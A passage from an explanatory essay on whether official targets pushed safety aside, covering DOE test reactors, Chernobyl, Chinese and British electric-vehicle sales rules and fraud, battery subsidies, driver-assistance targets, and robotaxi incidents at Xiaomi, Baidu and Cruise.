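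This is a good argument for test reactors, and the deadline probably did get some of them built sooner. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to its president in a Department of Energy statement (2026). Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer outside the programme, told NPR that the industry had rarely done anything so fast, and that a small reactor has a less severe worst case than a large one. But nothing in the argument required the date to be 4 July, and starting in October instead would have done very little harm. The Breakthrough Journal concedes that officials chose the date for effect and that it matched no specific need.

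Before startup, teams from across the department still read documents, interviewed staff on site and watched them demonstrate procedures. They listed problems, some of which the companies had to fix before starting, and reviewed the fixes. This is evidence that the department didn't simply approve everything. But the teams weren't independent, because they belonged to the department that had promised to meet the target.

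Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has been the pilot's most persistent critic. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), he called it "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities". He objected that the new orders left too much to the companies and replaced detailed requirements with vague ones that were hard to enforce. He was especially worried about security, because several of the designs use uranium enriched to a higher level, which thieves might want.

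Lyman also disputed what the tests had proved. After Antares started its reactor, the Department of Energy (2026) said the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Lyman called that statement false, as Daly (2026) reported in *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone*. He was right about this, since a test that produces almost no heat can't confirm that a reactor will stay safe when it is hot. Even after reaching criticality, Deployable still planned to test "inherent safety" and full-power operation.

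Lyman went too far when he said the test had "absolutely no bearing" on whether the Antares reactor would be safe. Engineers use computer models to predict how a reactor will behave in an accident, and measurements from a real core can show whether part of those models is wrong. The test was useful evidence about the physics, but the department oversold it.

### Audits and incidents since July 2026

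As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no published audit of the pilot and no reported accident at any of the four reactors. The lack of reported accidents is only slightly reassuring, because four small reactors running at little or no power for about half a year would probably have had none even if the new rules were much too weak.

The closest thing to an inquiry concerned the later cuts. On 20 November the senior Democrats on the two congressional panels that fund the department asked its acting inspector general to examine Project Velocity, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the changes, and what safety analysis the department had done beforehand. They also complained that the department had dropped standard reporting of injuries and incidents. If that is correct, a clean record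 at those sites will be weaker evidence of safety, because officials may hear about fewer problems.

The larger risk may come from commercial plants that copy the test reactors. The NRC had already said that where the Energy Department's safety analysis was sound, it would "build on that work, not repeat it". On 22 October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the department or the military (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

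Reusing good measurements is sensible, since a rushed schedule doesn't make a neutron count less accurate. Relying on the department's judgement that a design is safe is riskier, and Macfarlane argues that the NRC has to do its own separate analysis. Radiant alone hopes to make about 50 reactors a year, so a mistake missed in a hurried review of one prototype could be repeated in hundreds of plants.

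### Chernobyl's unit 4

People often cite Chernobyl as the most serious example of a reactor put into service too early to meet a deadline. Unit 4, which exploded in April 1986, first supplied electricity in December 1983. In *The Legacy of Chernobyl* (1990), the Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev argued that the plant's director signed the acceptance papers on 31 December 1983, before a required safety test was complete. Had he waited, workers and officials would have lost their bonuses for finishing on time.

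The test was meant to show that if the plant lost power, a turbine still spinning could run the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. Earlier attempts had failed, and staff were trying again on the night of the explosion.

If Medvedev is right, this is a clear case of a binding target displacing a safety step. Confirming it would take the acceptance certificate and the list of tests required before acceptance, which would show whether engineers could properly postpone the turbine test or the director falsely signed it off. Even then, the target would explain only part of the disaster. In INSAG-7, its 1992 reassessment of the accident, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group put much more weight than before on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reaction as they went in. Finishing the turbine test in 1983 might have made the experiment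 on the night of the accident unnecessary, but it would not have changed the control rods.

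## Electric vehicle targets, false sales and battery fires

China set targets for millions of electric vehicles, to be met by dozens of manufacturers. Unlike the reactors in a nuclear programme, the cars were too numerous for inspectors to check individually. Manufacturers reported tens of thousands of sales that were false or premature. Critics also say the government's subsidy rules pushed manufacturers towards batteries that were more likely to catch fire.

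### National targets and the money behind them

In 2012 China's State Council called for cumulative sales of 500,000 electric vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, by 2015 and 5 million by 2020. Makers had built just under 500,000 by the end of 2015, and total sales passed 5 million in 2020. The government then asked for electric vehicles to make up about 20% of new vehicle sales in 2025, a share they passed in 2022.

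These national targets were only guidance for carmakers. A binding target took effect in 2019, but it counted credits instead of cars. The International Energy Agency's summary *New Energy Vehicle (NEV) Mandate Policy* explains that carmakers needed credits equal to 10% of the conventional car market in 2019 and 12% in 2020. Each electric car earned up to six credits, so a carmaker whose electric cars all earned six could reach 12% with electric sales equal to 2% of its conventional sales.

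China relied more on generous subsidies than on strict targets to promote electric vehicles. The subsidies began in 2009 with the Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles project, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT 2019). KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, puts the combined central and local rebate at up to $9,000 per vehicle. Some cities also waived registration fees.

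In 2019 the subsidy changed but the 2020 target didn't, which helps separate their effects. Huajin Securities estimated in *新能源汽车补贴新政落地，基本符合预期* (2019) that the government cut the central subsidy by 50 to 60% that March. Sales had grown by more than 60% in 2018. In 2019 they fell by 4%, to 1.21 million, according to CCR (2020), even though the credit rule had just taken effect. The whole Chinese car market was shrinking that year, so the subsidy cut may not explain all of the fall.

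Subsidies also affected the type of car that makers built. CCR attributes the rapid growth of very small electric cars in 2017 to subsidy rules that favoured them. After the government tightened the technical requirements in 2018, makers moved to larger models. The national target can't explain that switch, because it counted small and large cars equally, but it may explain why the government offered such large subsidies.

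### The subsidy fraud of 2016

In early 2016 investigators began examining 90 manufacturers. In September the finance ministry named five that had illegally obtained 1.01 billion yuan for 2015. They said they had sold 3,547 vehicles that were in fact unfinished or unsold, according to China Daily's *Top 10 game-changing auto industry events in 2016* (2017).

Gemsea, a bus maker in Suzhou, faked documents for 1,131 vehicles and collected 261.6 million yuan, about 231,000 yuan for each one. The government revoked its production licence and made it repay all the subsidies it had received for the year, as IndustryWeek's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe* reports. The other four companies (Higer Bus, Wuzhoulong, Shaolin Bus and a bus-making arm of Chery) had claimed subsidies for vehicles they hadn't finished building, and the ministry fined them half of the amount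 involved. All five had to return the money they had obtained illegally and lost their right to later subsidies.

A second round of penalties covered seven more makers, some of which had sold real vehicles with inadequate batteries. Lifan had put too few battery cells in 1,353 cars, according to Millennium Post's *China punishes seven local automakers for green subsidy breaches*. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Chongqing Hengtong had sold 1,176 plug-in hybrid buses with inadequate batteries. The industry ministry in effect barred the makers from entering its catalogue of subsidised models. It gave them two months to fix the problems, after which it would review their applications.

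The 3,547 vehicles were only about 1% of the 331,000 electric vehicles sold in 2015, so they hardly changed the national count. Investigators estimated the total fraud at up to 10 billion yuan, of which the government had recovered 2.3 billion by March 2017, according to Caixin's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017). The state had paid out about 33 billion yuan in subsidies from 2009 to 2015. If the fraud did total 10 billion yuan and all of it came from those payments, nearly a third of the money went to fraudulent claims.

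The subsidy explains this fraud better than the sales target does. The first five firms all made buses, and they collected about 285,000 yuan per vehicle, several times the largest rebate on a car. Inventing small cars would have raised the national count just as much and attracted less attention, but it would have brought in less money.

The government responded partly by tying the subsidy to use. From 2017, a company that bought electric vehicles for its fleet had to drive each one 30,000 kilometres before the maker could claim the subsidy. This made it harder to claim for vehicles that didn't exist, because the mileage had to be faked too. The government later reduced the requirement to 20,000 kilometres.

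### The 2025 audit of old claims

That mileage rule was still causing disputes in 2025, when the industry ministry published an audit of claims for vehicles sold from 2016 to 2020. The ministry examined more than 75,000 vehicles, according to Burnett's Automotive World report *China*. The Standard's *China's Chery, BYD may have to repay subsidies after audit finds irregularities* reports that 21,725 of them, with subsidies worth 864.9 million yuan, didn't qualify. KrASIA's *BYD, Chery flagged in EV subsidy audit* attributes this to missing operating data and too few kilometres driven.

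Some reports overstated the role of BYD and Chery, the two best-known carmakers. KrASIA attributed the whole 864 million yuan to them, but Burnett puts their share at 383 million, or 44%. They had 12,636 of the disqualified vehicles, or 58%, by Reuters' count.

A disqualified claim is also weaker evidence of misreporting than a faked bus. Reuters' *Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars* (2025) reports that Chery denied its claims were improper. The company said it had already told the authorities about missing receipts for cars more than five years old, and that they had advised it to declare the cars anyway. The audit set out no penalties.

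The auditors rejected up to 29% of the vehicles they examined, but that rate can't be applied to the whole programme. The rejected vehicles were about 0.4% of the about 5 million electric vehicles China sold in those five years.

### Cars sold before anyone bought them

In 2025 attention turned to "zero-mileage used cars", which makers or dealers record as sold and then sell again before anyone has driven them. The practice takes two forms, one for cars sold in China and one for exports.

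One of China's main counts of retail car sales uses records of compulsory traffic insurance, so a maker can get a car counted as sold by insuring it before it has a buyer. Neta, an electric car brand, did this for at least 64,719 cars from January 2023 to March 2024, more than half of the 117,000 sales it reported, according to *China EV brands Zeekr, Neta inflated car sales using insurance scheme*, a Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld. Some of these cars were sold later, so Neta had counted real sales too early. One dealer said that many were still unsold in his warehouse.

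Zeekr, a brand owned by the carmaker Geely, recorded 2,737 sales in the city of Xiamen in December 2024, more than 14 times its monthly average there. The city's vehicle bureau registered only 271 Zeekr cars for licence plates. Reuters couldn't establish how many of the sales were premature, and some buyers may have registered their cars elsewhere or later. But plate registrations give a nearly independent count of sales, because buyers generally get plates when they receive their cars. Zeekr said the cars mentioned in press reports were for showroom display and that it had insured them for safety.

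The targets behind these early sales were mostly the companies' own monthly and quarterly ones. In July 2025 four dealer associations complained that makers' sales targets were forcing dealers to falsify sales. But the Neta dealer said the company began the practice in late 2022 to collect subsidies that were due to end that year, so national policy also played a part. China passed its 20% target the same year, three years early.

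Local governments were more involved in the exports. An exporter buys a new car, registers it, immediately relabels it as used and ships it abroad. The maker records a sale, and the exporter avoids the licensing rules for new cars. China exported 436,000 used vehicles in 2024, and a consultant to the dealers' association estimated that 90% were zero-mileage, according to *China auto industry inflates sales by exporting new cars as ‘used’*, another Reuters report, published in Pakistan Today. Caixin's *China’s Growing Trade of Unused ‘Used’ Cars Threatens Automakers’ Global Expansion* (2025) puts the share at about 80%. These estimates imply roughly 350,000 to 390,000 zero-mileage vehicles. Most were petrol cars, so the trade inflated total car sales much more than electric car sales.

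Several groups gained from it:

- Makers recorded revenue and got rid of cars that were hard to sell in China.
- Dealers earned bonuses for reaching sales targets.
- One exporter made 10,000 yuan on an electric car that had cost 40,000.
- Local officials could report more economic activity, because the exporter both bought and sold each car and both transactions raised local figures.

Reuters found public documents in which 20 local governments described their support for the trade. Shenzhen promised to expand it to help reach a target of 400,000 vehicle exports a year. Guangzhou, which normally limits registrations to reduce traffic and pollution, gave exporters extra quotas for petrol cars. Few of the other arguments that blame a target have such direct written evidence, although Shenzhen's target was for exports rather than electric cars in use. Officials had the same career incentives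 as the mayors who reported false growth figures.

Cui Dongshu, secretary general of the China Passenger Car Association, defended the trade, saying it gave carmakers a way into countries with rising trade barriers. But buyers abroad often had nowhere to get their cars repaired, and carmakers that had paid for proper dealerships couldn't match the traders' prices.

Regulators have made the exports harder without banning them. Under a November 2025 notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (*关于进一步加强二手车出口管理工作的通知*, 2025) and three other agencies, exporters have since January 2026 needed a document from the maker to ship a vehicle within 180 days of its registration. The document must name the destination and the places that will service the car. This should help foreign buyers and block traders whom the maker hasn't approved. It does less to stop inflated sales, since a maker that wants the extra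 sale can sign the document. The industry ministry was planning in July 2025 to ban resale inside China within six months of registration, according to a publication run by the carmakers' association.

### How British carmakers met 22% with 19.8%

British carmakers missed their headline target of 22% zero-emission cars in 2024, and they did not fake any sales to meet it. They registered 374,791 zero-emission cars out of 1,893,231, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Trading Schemes (VETS) 2024 final compliance information* (2026). That was about 41,700 fewer than the target required.

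Makers covered the gap mainly by selling cleaner petrol cars and hybrids. For each of these cars, a maker earns one credit for every gram of carbon dioxide per kilometre below its baseline, and 167 credits count as one electric car. In 2024 makers sold 1,518,440 cars that weren't zero-emission, and on average these emitted 7.3% less than the baseline, or about 10 grams per kilometre. That gives

(10 × 1,518,440) ÷ 167 ≈ 91,000 electric cars

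or 4.8% of the market, close to the department's own figure of 4.7%. Adding 4.7% to the real 19.8% produces the official "equivalent" of 24.5%. Makers also borrowed allowances worth 1.2% of registrations from future years, which they must repay with interest of 3.5% a year.

For some firms, the gap between the electric cars they were credited with and those they sold was much wider. Only 9.6% of Toyota's cars were zero-emission, but its hybrids' emissions were so far below its baseline that, by the same arithmetic, they were worth about 17,100 more electric cars. Added to the 10,961 it sold, that would take Toyota well past the 25,134 it needed, before any limit on conversion. Suzuki needed 4,929 electric cars and sold none. Its slightly cleaner petrol cars were worth about 470, and it bought 755 allowances from other makers, so it must have borrowed most of the rest.

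This trading also made it less expensive to miss the target. Under the scheme's original terms, a maker with no other way to comply owed the government £15,000 for each car it was short, according to Transport Scotland's *Enforcement, Sanctions and Monitoring*. But makers could buy allowances for under £5,000 per car, so they would have had little reason to rush an unsafe model to market to avoid that expense.

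The credits make sense when a hybrid burns less petrol, because that reduces emissions, but they are harder to defend when the reduction exists only in the official rating. Ratings for plug-in hybrids depend on an assumption about how often drivers use the battery instead of the engine. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, wants to update that assumption so that carmakers earn credit only for real-world reductions (Topping, 2026, *Nigel Topping CMG to the Rt Hon Heidi Alexander MP*).

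The carmakers' trade body complained in 2026 that electric cars would reach only 27% of sales against a required 33%. Evans (2026), in *Factcheck*, cites an estimate that the flexibilities reduced the real requirement to about 25%. By that estimate, carmakers would be ahead of the real requirement despite appearing six points short of the headline target. Jervis (2026), in *UK hits EV sales targets!*, reports that more than a third of new registrations in November 2026 were electric. That month Salisbury (2026), in *Reports suggest government set to cut 2030 EV sales target to 60%*, described press reports that ministers might lower the 2030 target from 80% to 60%.

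### Did subsidies make batteries more dangerous?

The safety complaint in China concerns energy density, the amount of energy a battery stores per kilogram. A battery with higher energy density takes a car further for the same weight. From 2017 the government refused to subsidise electric cars whose batteries fell below a minimum density, and it multiplied the subsidy for those well above it. The Beijing Municipal Government published the 2018 rules in *新能源汽车推广补贴方案及产品技术要求* and also published the 2019 rules.

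| Year | Minimum density (Wh/kg) | Subsidy multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 90 | 1.0, or 1.1 above 120 |
| 2018 | 105 | 0.6 from 105, 1.0 from 120, 1.1 from 140, 1.2 from 160 |
| 2019 | 125 | 0.8 from 125, 0.9 from 140, 1.0 from 160 |
| 2020 | 125 | As in 2019 |

In 2018, a car with a range of 350 kilometres and a 50 kilowatt-hour battery had a basic subsidy of 45,000 yuan. If its energy consumption neither raised nor lowered the subsidy, it received 27,000 yuan with an energy density of 119 watt-hours per kilogram, the full 45,000 with 120, and 54,000 with 160. One extra watt-hour per kilogram could therefore be worth 18,000 yuan.

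A maker can raise a battery's energy density by changing the cell chemistry. Nickel-rich cells store more energy per kilogram than lithium iron phosphate cells but tend to break down at lower temperatures. A failing cell can heat nearby cells until they fail too, which engineers call thermal runaway.

The rule measured energy density across the whole battery pack, so a maker could also raise it by using lighter casings or less insulation between cells. Raising a 50 kilowatt-hour pack from 140 to 160 watt-hours per kilogram means removing about 45 kilograms. If some of that weight was there to stop a fire from spreading, removing it would make the pack less safe.

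The minimum rose by 39% in two years, which gave makers little time to test new packs. Besides the subsidy, makers faced pressure from buyers who wanted more range. The state also had separate technology goals of 300 Wh/kg for cells and 260 Wh/kg for whole packs by 2020, according to DieselNet, a reference site on engine and vehicle rules. Makers might have moved to denser cells without the subsidy, though perhaps more slowly.

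In 2019 the government weakened the incentive. The same car now received between 14,400 and 18,000 yuan, so going from the lowest tier to the highest was worth 3,600 yuan instead of 27,000. Huajin Securities, a broker, interpreted the lack of a higher density tier as a sign of concern for safety. IEA's *Financial Subsidy Policy for the Promotion and Application of New Energy Vehicles* records that the notice's aims did include stronger quality supervision "to ensure vehicle safety". In 2020 the government raised the minimum range from 250 to 300 kilometres but left the minimum density at 125, according to ICCT's *China announced 2020–2022 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2020). It kept that minimum density until the subsidy ended in 2022.

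Makers' later choices are some of the best evidence that the rule had affected their earlier ones. Huajin predicted that cheaper iron phosphate batteries would spread once the subsidy fell, and by 2021 they had overtaken nickel-based ones in China. Iron phosphate packs had also improved by then, so the subsidy can't fully explain their earlier decline.

It is much harder to show that the rule caused fires. China's market regulator counted at least 40 electric vehicle fires in 2018, when about 2.6 million electric vehicles were on the road, or 1.5 fires per 100,000. The fire service recorded 640 in the first three months of 2022, among 8.9 million vehicles, an annual rate of 29 per 100,000. The two figures can't show a trend, because the regulator's count was only a minimum and the fire service probably recorded many minor fires. The fire service's own figures, which are more comparable, show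 that fires rose by 32% from the same months of 2021 while the number of electric vehicles rose by about 62%, so the rate per vehicle fell by nearly a fifth.

Electric cars may well burn less often than petrol ones. Sweden's civil contingencies agency recorded 3.8 fires per 100,000 electric and hybrid cars in 2022, compared with 68 per 100,000 cars of all kinds. The second figure includes arson and many older vehicles, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Even a low overall rate wouldn't show that the density rule was safe, because that depends on whether electric cars with denser batteries burn more often than those with less dense ones. Fire rates by battery density, adjusted for the age and use of the cars, would show this, but Chinese regulators don't appear to have published any.

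Recalls suggest that immature designs were also to blame. In June 2019 the carmaker NIO recalled 4,803 of its ES8 cars, about two-fifths of the number it had delivered by the end of 2018, after several had caught fire. The company traced the problem to wiring inside the battery that could get pinched and short-circuit. Badly placed wires can occur even in a battery with stable cells, but a maker hurrying to meet next year's threshold is more likely to miss them.

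Chinese regulators were still worried about hurried testing in October 2026, when four of them moved to require at least a year of environmental validation for new models, according to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026). The old subsidy had ended almost four years earlier, and electric vehicles had long passed 20% of sales. The price war, in which makers also competed on new models and driver-assistance systems, is a more likely reason for the haste than the density rule or the sales target.

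## Self-driving cars, official targets and competition

By 2025 Chinese carmakers were also competing over how much of the driving their cars could do. Official bodies had set targets for this too, so self-driving cars offer a way to compare pressure from targets with pressure from competitors.

Engineers sort driving automation into numbered levels. At level 2, driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and is responsible throughout. At level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within the area it is designed for. Confusing level 2 with level 3 is dangerous because a driver who thinks the car is driving itself may be looking at a phone when they need to intervene.

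### Who set the targets, and how they stand

China's best-known targets come from an industry roadmap of November 2020, which called for level 2 and level 3 cars to make up 50% of new car sales in 2025 and 70% in 2030, and for level 4 cars to reach 20% in 2030. According to Caixin Global's *China Wants Self-Driving Tech in Half of New Cars by 2025* (2020), a national innovation centre published the roadmap at the direction of the industry ministry. The 2025 target was double the goal set in 2017, and only about 10% of new cars had level 2 systems at the time. The government planned to base policy on the roadmap, but it set no penalty for carmakers if sales fell short of the targets.

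The government's own strategy of February 2020 seems to have contained no such shares, although people often cite it as their source. Xinhua's *China aims to scale production of conditional automated vehicles by 2025* (2020) describes the strategy's aims for 2025 as "scale production" of level 3 cars and the use of level 4 cars in specific settings. A summary by NEDO, a Japanese government research agency, gives no percentage either. In an earlier draft, China's planning agency had proposed that "intelligent vehicles" make up over half of all sales in 2020, according to Aurora's *China releases intelligent auto development strategy* (2018).

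Some local governments set their own targets. In 2022, Shanghai's government set a minimum share for level 2 and level 3 cars in the city's 2025 car production. This target is closer to the growth targets that shaped Chinese mayors' careers, but it applied to only one city.

Level 2 cars made up 55.7% of sales in the first half of 2024, according to ministry data cited by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) reports that the share reached 70.5% in 2026. China therefore passed the roadmap's 2025 target early and its 2030 target about four years early, almost entirely with level 2 cars. Sina's *我国L3级自动驾驶准入车型有哪些* (2026) reports that the ministry had approved only two level 3 models by October 2026. Because the roadmap counted levels 2 and 3 together, officials could report success with hardly any level 3 cars on the road.

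The share also includes cars whose drivers don't use the feature. A Changan executive quoted by Gasgoo said that 20.9% of cars had navigation assistance for city streets but that usage was below 6.3%. In a broker's survey, 20% of owners said they were afraid to use it.

Deployment of level 4 cars is far behind the goal. *China unveils roadmap for 85% NEV sales by 2040* (Li, 2025) describes a newer industry roadmap that projects level 4 cars will be commonplace by 2040.

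Dubai wants 25% of all journeys to be autonomous by 2030. By August 2026, its robotaxi service had 48 vehicles in active use and was completing about 50 trips a day, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai accelerates autonomous mobility as Robotaxi hits 4 m km, 97% satisfaction*. Public transport, shared vehicles and taxis together carried 1.9 million riders a day, a quarter of which is 475,000.

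But the target covers all modes of transport, and Dubai's metro is already driverless. It carried 275.4 million passengers in 2024, or about 750,000 a day, according to ITU's *Dubai’s self-driving transport strategy*. That is roughly 40% of the 1.9 million, so by that measure Dubai has already passed 25%. Counting private car journeys lowers the share to 9%, according to Dubizzle's *RTA Vision Regarding Self-Driving Transport*, a company blog post. Dubai could make much of its remaining progress by building more metro lines, without adding any robotaxis.

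Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority is responsible for the target and also controls how the services operate, which is a warning sign. So far, though, it doesn't seem to have rushed. The robotaxis had covered more than 4 million kilometres for 7,613 passenger trips, or over 500 kilometres per trip, so most of the driving must have been for testing or without passengers.

The Japanese government wanted driverless services in about 50 places by around fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2026, and in more than 100 by fiscal 2027. It subsidised local trials but did not fine towns that were late. By the spring of 2025, fewer than a dozen places had level 4 approval, so Japan is unlikely to have reached 50 on time unless it counted services with safety staff on board.

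An incident in the town of Eiheiji suggests that the Japanese target put little pressure on operators. In October 2023 a driverless cart there, part of Japan's first level 4 service, bumped into a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the operator stopped the service for more than four months while engineers made the cart better at recognising bicycles.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province and caught fire. The three university students inside died. Roadworks had closed part of the motorway and diverted traffic into the opposite lane, according to Jiemian's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a level 2 feature that controls speed, changes lanes and takes motorway ramps.

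Xiaomi released a timeline from the car's data, which Carscoops and KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reported:

- At 22:44:24 the car, which had been travelling at 116 km/h, warned of an obstacle and began to brake.
- At 22:44:25 the driver took over, steered left and pressed the brake to 31%.
- At 22:44:26 the driver steered slightly right and increased the braking to 38%.
- Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

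The driver therefore had two to four seconds between the warning and the impact, during which the car would have covered roughly 60 to 120 metres at these speeds. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 65 metres of hard braking on a dry road, and a driver who takes one second to react travels another 32 metres first. Even a driver who braked as hard as possible might not have stopped in time.

Xiaomi's marketing of the feature matters because a driver who was watching the road might have noticed the roadworks before the warning. The company had called the system "smart driving" and changed the label to "assisted driving" after the crash. The car was the base model, which relied on cameras and lacked the lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) of the more expensive versions, according to Gizmochina (2025).

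In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a recall of nearly 117,000 base-model SU7s, saying the motorway feature might fail to recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. Xiaomi fixed this with a software update. The recall shows that Xiaomi had sold the feature before it was good enough, but it doesn't prove that the defect caused the crash in Anhui.

On 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash, the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of carmakers and their suppliers. According to an account of the meeting that Reuters reviewed, officials told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements. Carmakers also had to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance software on customers, and needed approval before changing these systems through remote updates.

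The limits on updates concerned a specific safety step, testing software before it reaches owners. A carmaker that sends unfinished software to thousands of owners is using public roads for tests it could have done with its own trained drivers. However, the ministry had already announced tighter control of software updates in February, a month before the crash, so the deaths can't have been its only reason for the limits.

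### An official target or a rival's product?

No public document appears to tie Xiaomi's choices to an official target, and the dates make a connection unlikely. Xiaomi launched the SU7 in March 2024, and level 2 cars made up 55.7% of sales in that half-year. The industry had passed the 2025 target, and Xiaomi faced no penalty for selling cars without level 2 features.

The roadmap also counted all level 2 cars equally, whether they only kept their lane and distance or could also change lanes and take motorway exits by themselves. A company that cared only about the official share could have fitted the simplest level 2 system.

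Buyers did care about the difference. Gasgoo says companies competed for years to claim the most advanced system, inventing grades such as "L2.5" and "L2.9" and counting the cities their navigation covered. In February 2025, weeks before the crash, BYD made its driver-assistance system standard on every model priced above 100,000 yuan and included it in most cheaper ones. In March, Xiaomi raised its own sales target for the year from 300,000 cars to 350,000.

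Competition can reduce sales of an unsafe product, but often only after someone has been hurt. Orders for the SU7 fell by 55% in April to about 36,000, according to a Deutsche Bank estimate reported by Fortune (2025), and the bank listed the crash as one of several causes. Before a crash, customers can easily compare prices and features but have little idea how thoroughly a company has tested its software. This is a version of the multitasking problem in which buyers, rather than an employer, reward what they can easily observe.

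Some companies have since tried to make safety easier to sell. In May 2026 BYD offered a one-year guarantee covering accidents during proper use of its city navigation. Gasgoo reports that after BYD offered a similar guarantee for automatic parking, use rose from 21% to 93%, with accident rates near zero. A company that pays for accidents has more reason to prevent them, but how much more depends on what it accepts as proper use.

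Critics of targets could reply that the roadmap influenced the regulator instead of the carmakers. The industry ministry both directed the roadmap and wrote the safety rules, so an official who wanted level 2 systems to spread would have had a reason to delay strict rules. By August 2026, about 61 million passenger cars in China had these systems, but no mandatory safety standard for them was in force. However, the United States had no such target, and its federal government also let carmakers sell level 2 systems without a dedicated mandatory standard. Regulators often write rules for a new product only after it is on sale, so the delay is weak evidence against the target.

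### Standards and permits up to late 2026

China's first mandatory standard for level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) says it also covers data recording, user instructions and user training. Cars must monitor the driver and lock the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated misuse. Regulators will assess each system through track tests, road trials and document reviews. The standard applies to new models seeking approval, so it will do little about the millions of cars already on the road.

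The ministry began work on its driver-assistance standard in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). That was before the fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash, though the crash may have made the rules stricter or brought them forward. According to an automated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), the crash led regulators to finalise stricter rules.

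The 2020 strategy called for large-scale production of level 3 cars by 2025, but officials let that date pass. The ministry granted the first two permits, to Changan and BAIC, only in December 2025. Changan's model can drive itself only on designated expressways in Chongqing, within a single lane and in heavy traffic. China.com's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中* (2026) explains that the permits also come with conditions, including monitoring of the cars in use.

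In October 2026 the ministry was still working on a second batch. BYD had a permit to test level 3 cars at up to 120 km/h but did not expect to sell the technology until around 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires carmakers to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

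Missing the target date was probably the safest response. The ministry controlled the permits and could have approved a dozen models in 2025 to claim it had met the target. It let the date pass instead, perhaps because the target was loosely worded and carried no penalty, and because a fatal crash in a level 3 car would have been hard to blame on the driver.

### Robotaxi failures and the pause in permits

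On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. The police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days later, says that several cars crashed into the stopped robotaxis from behind and that one passenger was stuck for almost two hours.

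According to the column, the cars lost their connection with Baidu's remote computers, so each one followed its emergency rule and stopped where it was. Stopping is sensible for one car that loses its connection, but not for 100 cars on main roads at once. The police thought a system fault was the likely cause. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published the details.

China then stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add vehicles or expand to new cities, and regulators told local governments to review their own safety. China gradually resumed issuing permits after the review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The ministries didn't confirm any of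 this publicly. An earlier freeze, in late 2024, followed protests by people who feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, so it is not evidence of caution about safety.

The pause lasted about three months. It is evidence that the government would slow the industry after a failure, even though an official roadmap called for level 4 cars to reach 20% of sales by 2030. The pause was also short, which is consistent with the government wanting to keep up with the United States. Shenzhen revised its rules in May, during the pause, to allow robotaxis more widely from 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

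The iFeng column also says that the managers of Baidu's self-driving business had pursued test mileage and numbers of permits, and shifted their focus to profit after the outage. If so, the company had set these numerical targets itself. The column doesn't show that anyone skipped testing what the cars would do when they lost their connection.

### Cruise, a company with no government quota

The American company Cruise is a useful comparison, because no government had told it how many robotaxis to run. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her. The robotaxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact. The car then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres and seriously injuring her.

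Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and did not mention the dragging. The department said the staff had played a video that ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to show the whole video but that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

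Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

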